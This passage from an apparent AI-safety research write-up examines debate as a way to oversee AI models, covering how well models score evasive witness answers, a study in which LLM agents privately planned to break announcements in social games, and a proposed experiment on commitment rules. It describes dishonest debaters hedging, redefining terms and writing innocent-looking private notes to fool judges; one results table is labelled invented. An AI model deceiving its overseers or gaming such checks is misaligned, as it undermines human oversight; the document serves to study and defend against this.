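| What they assessed | Agreement among people | Average agreement between models and people |
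|---|---|---|
| Class of commitment | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Benefit score | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty score | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The models usually classified an answer's relevance and clarity correctly, but their scores are inflated because most answers were relevant and clear. They were poor at identifying what an answer committed the witness to. In one case, the expert witness admitted that a court had once rejected a line of testimony connected to his. A model first labeled this answer detrimental, then changed the label to beneficial because he was limiting the damage. A dishonest debater could use the same kind of hedging to make a concession look harmless.

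Larger models did better, but versions designed to reason at length did worse at identifying penalties. Most models also failed to spot contradictions reliably, though the transcripts contained too few contradictions for a firm conclusion. Even the human annotators had an average detection rate of only 25% when Zheng and colleagues compared them with one another, so it seems that when one annotator saw a contradiction, another usually didn't.

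These were fairly small or old models, and current ones may do much better. Researchers who use a model to score debates should still compare its scores with human scores on debates from the end of training, when evasion is likely to be most subtle.

The four classes are most useful for counting non-answers. They are less suited to judging a whole strategy, because the annotators considered only each answer's immediate effect. A witness who avoids a question now to prevent a worse admission later loses half a point, even if this works. The classes also do not distinguish a small concession from an outright admission of guilt.

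### Separating planned deception from later drift

When a debater's story changes, a researcher will want to know whether the debater planned the change. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell planned changes from unplanned ones in simple games between AI agents. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan saying what it would announce and what it would really do. It then made a non-binding announcement to the group, heard the others' and chose its action.

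Comparing the three stages gives four possibilities:

| Announcement matches private plan? | Action matches announcement? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest |
| No | Yes | Planned to deceive, but did as it announced |
| Yes | No | Changed course after an honest announcement |
| No | No | Planned the deception and carried it out |

An agent also breaks its commitment when it does something it neither planned nor announced, but Shi and colleagues don't count that breach as planned.

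Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played ten rounds of six different games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive dish and let the others help pay for it. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2, agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time in this game, and they had privately planned more than nine in ten of those breaches. In another game, one player has to volunteer to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 agents had planned only 4.5% of their breaches in that game, and most came from agents that had announced their intentions honestly.

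A record of public statements would have shown broken commitments in both games, but not this difference or whether the breaches did any harm. In the restaurant game, Llama agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

The results also changed as the agents gained experience. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements in the volunteering game rose from 10% to over 30% within a few rounds. A single measurement could therefore make a model look much more or less trustworthy than it later turned out to be.

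Before its first speech, each debater could write a private note stating which answer it believes, what it means by its main terms and which of its planned claims the evidence doesn't support. If the dishonest debater in the waterworks case writes that the pump had already stopped but that it will say "running" and redefine the word if challenged, its evasion is planned. An honest debater whose third speech gives "running" a different meaning from the one in its note has probably just lost track.

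Private notes are text written by the model, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect what is going on inside it, so they call their measure self-reported. If training ever rewarded or punished debaters for their notes, they could learn to write innocent-looking notes. Researchers should keep the notes out of the reward, hide them from the judge, and compare them with the answers that earlier copies give under questioning.

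Private text may also reveal how deception develops. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used agents' private reflections to tell deliberate lies from errors as the agents adapted to a competitive bidding task. When this adaptation favoured deception, the agents' stated intentions generally shifted from choosing to deceive to improving their existing deceptions. A dishonest debater trained under a commitment rule might similarly shift to improving its cover story.

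Researchers don't always need to establish intent. *Trilemma* (2026) counts an agent as attempting to deceive if it systematically tries to make another believe something false, whatever it intends. In a debate experiment with assigned answers, researchers already know which side is arguing for the false answer. The private notes are more useful for understanding the honest side's mistakes, and researchers need to count those mistakes separately.

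### A decisive experiment

A good test of a commitment rule would use debaters trained from the same model, on the same questions and with the same total number of words. Half would train under the rule and half without it. Researchers would then test both groups on new questions, with and without the rule.

The questions should have known answers that depend on long documents written after the models' training data ends, so that the judge can't answer from memory. For each question, the researchers would use the same wrong answer in every version of the debate. They would also vary which side speaks first.

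The test could use the rule from the waterworks example, which combines a visible record with penalties for refusing to answer and for withdrawing a claim. The debates without the rule should include just as many questions, and the judge should see the answers. Otherwise, a benefit from asking questions could look like a benefit from binding debaters to their answers. The only differences would be that there would be no record and that debaters could refuse to answer or change their story without a penalty.

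These invented results show how to read the experiment:

| How the debaters trained | Judge accuracy when tested without the rule | Judge accuracy when tested with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 60% | 72% |
| With the rule | 57% | 63% |

Adding the rule to debates between models that had never seen it raises accuracy by 12 points. But using the rule throughout training would raise accuracy only from 60% to 63%, so nine of those points are lost once the debaters have learned to deal with it. The 57% accuracy after the rule is removed would suggest that they also picked up habits, such as vagueness, that mislead judges even without the rule. If accuracy with the rule were 71% after training instead of 63%, the rule would have kept 11 of the 12 points.

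Judge accuracy should be the main result, because a rule can help the judge without exposing the dishonest debater. The researchers should also report how often the judge sees each side contradict itself. People who know the correct answer, but not which group a debate came from, could check whether each contradiction was real and whether it mattered. These results, together with the measures of evasion and the private notes, would show whether the dishonest debater had become vaguer, settled on a consistent lie or been caught less often.

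The judge also needs a chance to adapt. If it learned from early debates that a contradiction justifies 80% confidence that a debater is deceptive, it will punish too many honest debaters after the true figure has fallen to 55%. The researchers could test one judge with fixed instructions and another that receives updated error rates, measured on a separate set of questions.

Training should continue until accuracy and the measures of evasion stop changing. The researchers could also freeze the honest debater and train a new opponent only to beat it under the rule. The rule is more convincing if it still works against this opponent, because its earlier success could have come from both debaters no longer improving.

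To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gain at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 240 debates with the rule and 240 without. For the three-point gain, they would need about 4,100 of each, though using the same questions with and without the rule could reduce that number. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because even thousands of debates between one trained pair would measure only what that pair happened to learn.

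Before a full training run, researchers could use less compute by imitating training with best-of-N selection, as Arcadia Alignment did. In debates with and without the rule, both debaters would choose the best of many drafts for each speech. If the rule's benefit shrank steadily as the number of drafts grew, that would be an early sign of evasion. If it didn't shrink, the researchers would still need the full run, because best-of-N selection can't show what debaters would learn over many questions.
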